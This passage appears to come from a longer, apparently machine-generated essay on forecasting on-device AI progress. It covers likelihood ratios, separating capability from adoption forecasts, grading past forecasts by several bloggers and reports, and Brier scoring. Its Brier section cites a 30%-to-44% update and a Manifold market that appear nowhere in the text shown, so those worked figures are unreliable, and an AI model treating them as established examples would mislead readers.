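**combined ratio = ratio for A × ratio for B once A is known**

Once people know that bandwidth rose by half, they should expect a small model to speed up by about half, whether or not laptops will match Fable 5 in 2029. If the chance of that speedup is 95% in both cases, the second ratio is 1 and observing the speedup adds nothing to the forecast. A speedup of only 10% would have added information, because it would have pointed to a limit other than bandwidth.

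It's easier to group observations by cause and give each group one ratio. A company's announcement, the press coverage of it and a third-party site that reposts the scores belong together. Results that depend on the same base model also belong together. PrismML built Bonsai 27B from Qwen3.6-27B and its successors from Qwen3.8-27B, so one strong Qwen release could improve both the results of the equal-memory contest and the RTX 5090 lag in the same month.

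Bad news also tends to come in clusters. If memory stays expensive until 2028, phone makers may hold back several features at once, and a forecaster who counts each as a separate failure will become too pessimistic. If Qwen's developer stopped publishing weights, that alone could cause misses on half the rows in the table.

### Keeping capability and adoption apart

None of the ten milestones involves memory prices or phone sales, because those say very little about when the first device will manage something. They matter for a different forecast, such as whether half of the phones in use will have 12 GB of memory by the end of 2031. The two combine like this:

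**chance of both = chance of capability × chance of adoption given capability**

As an illustration, a forecaster might give the phone question 60%, and widespread ownership 50% if the phone question resolves to yes. The chance of both is then 30%. If memory prices rise again in late 2027 and the forecaster gives this a ratio of 0.7 for ownership, the odds of ownership fall from 1 to 0.7, so the 50% becomes 41%. The phone question stays at 60%, and the chance of both falls to 25%.

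A forecaster with a single number for "on-device AI takes off" would have responded to the same news by lowering the forecast for capability as well, without good reason. The opposite mistake is probably more common. When a new flagship phone gets a record score, people become more confident that ordinary users will soon have the same capability, even though most of those users bought their phones years ago.

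Some news should change both forecasts. If Apple shipped its flash-based model on phones with 8 GB, that would show that such models can run with less working memory than they need now. Ownership of 12 GB phones would also no longer be the right thing to forecast, since many more phones could run the model.

A forecast about use also needs a separate question from one about ownership, settled by a survey or by a company's figures for active users. The blogger solresol, who published a timeline for each class of hardware in July 2026, points out that people can have free access to AI tools and still not use them.

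### Forecasts already on record

Few published forecasts about on-device AI have come due. One that has is a 2024 prediction in the *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, that strong results from Apple's research would add momentum to personal on-device AI. State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* grades this as a miss. Momentum did grow through 2025, but the report credits small open-weight models and the spread of NPUs rather than Apple's research. Apple's rebuilt Siri slipped to 2026, and Apple agreed to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters.

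The grade is fair, and the report's description of the mistake, "right trend, wrong protagonist", is useful. The prediction combined a claim about what would happen with a claim about who would cause it. The original gave no probability, but if the trend had, say, an 80% chance and Apple's research had a 30% chance of being an important cause of it, the joint forecast should have been only 24%. The prediction also gave no test for "momentum" or way to measure Apple's share of it, so even the grade depends on judgement.

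State of AI Report also admits to treating good papers as a sign that good products would follow. Apple would probably have published efficient-inference research whether or not it was about to ship a strong assistant, so the papers should have had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The report now tracks whether Apple's own models improve enough to take back the work from Gemini, which is similar to the milestone about agentic tasks.

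Doubleword's half-joking forecast is easier to score because it had a date. It predicted that the open-weight lag would be zero on 3 December 2026, and Raschka's figure of 93 days means it was off by about three months. The same blog post reported that the average lag across 18 benchmarks had been flat at just under five months. Extending that line would have given a better forecast, off by about two months.

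On coding, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks the gap had grown slightly. The flat average was therefore a poor guide to individual benchmarks.

Pateder's forecast is still open, and it is more carefully built than most. It applies only to benchmark scores, with equal performance in real use expected 6 to 12 months later, so the laptop question could resolve to yes in early 2029 and owners might not notice until 2030. The forecast is conservative on hardware because it assumes laptops won't improve, and by the arithmetic above it is also conservative on models, at least for short reasoning tasks. The first serious check comes at the end of 2027.

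solresol expects something equivalent to Fable 5 on ordinary office computers around September to November 2029. The forecast adds up several delays: 4 to 8 months from the frontier to open weights, 10 to 20 more to reach a gaming card and 12 more to reach an office machine. That makes 26 to 40 months, or August 2028 to October 2029 counting from Fable 5's release, so the published date sits at the slow end of the blogger's own range. The step for gaming cards looks slow too. It implies a lag of 14 to 28 months, while the best models for an RTX 5090 in April 2026 were about 12 and 15 months behind. The blogger admits to a terrible forecasting record, with a habit of predicting progress that is too slow.

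| Forecast | Made | Due | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple's research drives on-device AI (State of AI Report) | 2024 | No date in the wording | Miss, by its own grading |
| Open-weight lag reaches zero (Doubleword) | June 2026 | 3 December 2026 | Miss by 93 days |
| GLM 5.2's level on an RTX 5090 (Osman) | Mid-2026 | Late 2027 | Open, and looks cautious |
| Fable 5's level on an ordinary MacBook Air (Pateder) | June 2026 | Early 2029 | Open |
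| Fable 5's level on office computers (solresol) | July 2026 | Autumn 2029 | Open |

Other people should be able to check whether a forecast came true. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) recalls predicting in December that a single professional graphics card would run a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5, and says this had happened by March. He names no benchmark, so nobody else can confirm the success, and it shouldn't add much confidence in his forecast for the RTX 5090. That forecast is easier to check because GLM-5.2 has a published score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

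### Calibration and the Brier score

None of the forecasts in the table has a probability attached, so readers can check whether they were early or late but not whether the forecasters were well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

The Brier score is the usual way to grade a probability. For a yes-or-no question it is:

**Brier score = (probability − outcome)²**

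The outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lower scores are better. Someone who always forecasts 50% gets 0.25. In the illustrative update above, moving from 30% to 44% would improve the score from 0.49 to 0.31 if the laptop question resolved to yes, and worsen it from 0.09 to 0.19 if it resolved to no.

For a question with several possible answers, the score is the sum of the same calculation for each answer. The traders' odds in the Manifold market score 0.13 if the right year is 2026 and 1.27 if it's 2027. Spreading the probability evenly over the five options would have scored 0.80 either way, so the traders' confidence makes their score much better if the answer is 2026 and considerably worse if it's 2027.

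Calibration isn't enough by itself. A forecaster who gives every milestone a 30% chance, in a field where 30% of them happen, is perfectly calibrated but has an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). One who gives 90% to the milestones that happen and 10% to the rest scores 0.01 and is more useful to a product planner.

It takes many forecasts to tell skill from luck. If a well-calibrated person makes ten independent forecasts at 70%, there is a more than 90% chance that between five and nine of them will come true. The milestones here aren't independent, so ten of them provide less evidence of skill than ten independent forecasts would. A forecaster could learn more from the same table by recording a probability for each row every quarter and comparing the scores with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that the present lag never changes.
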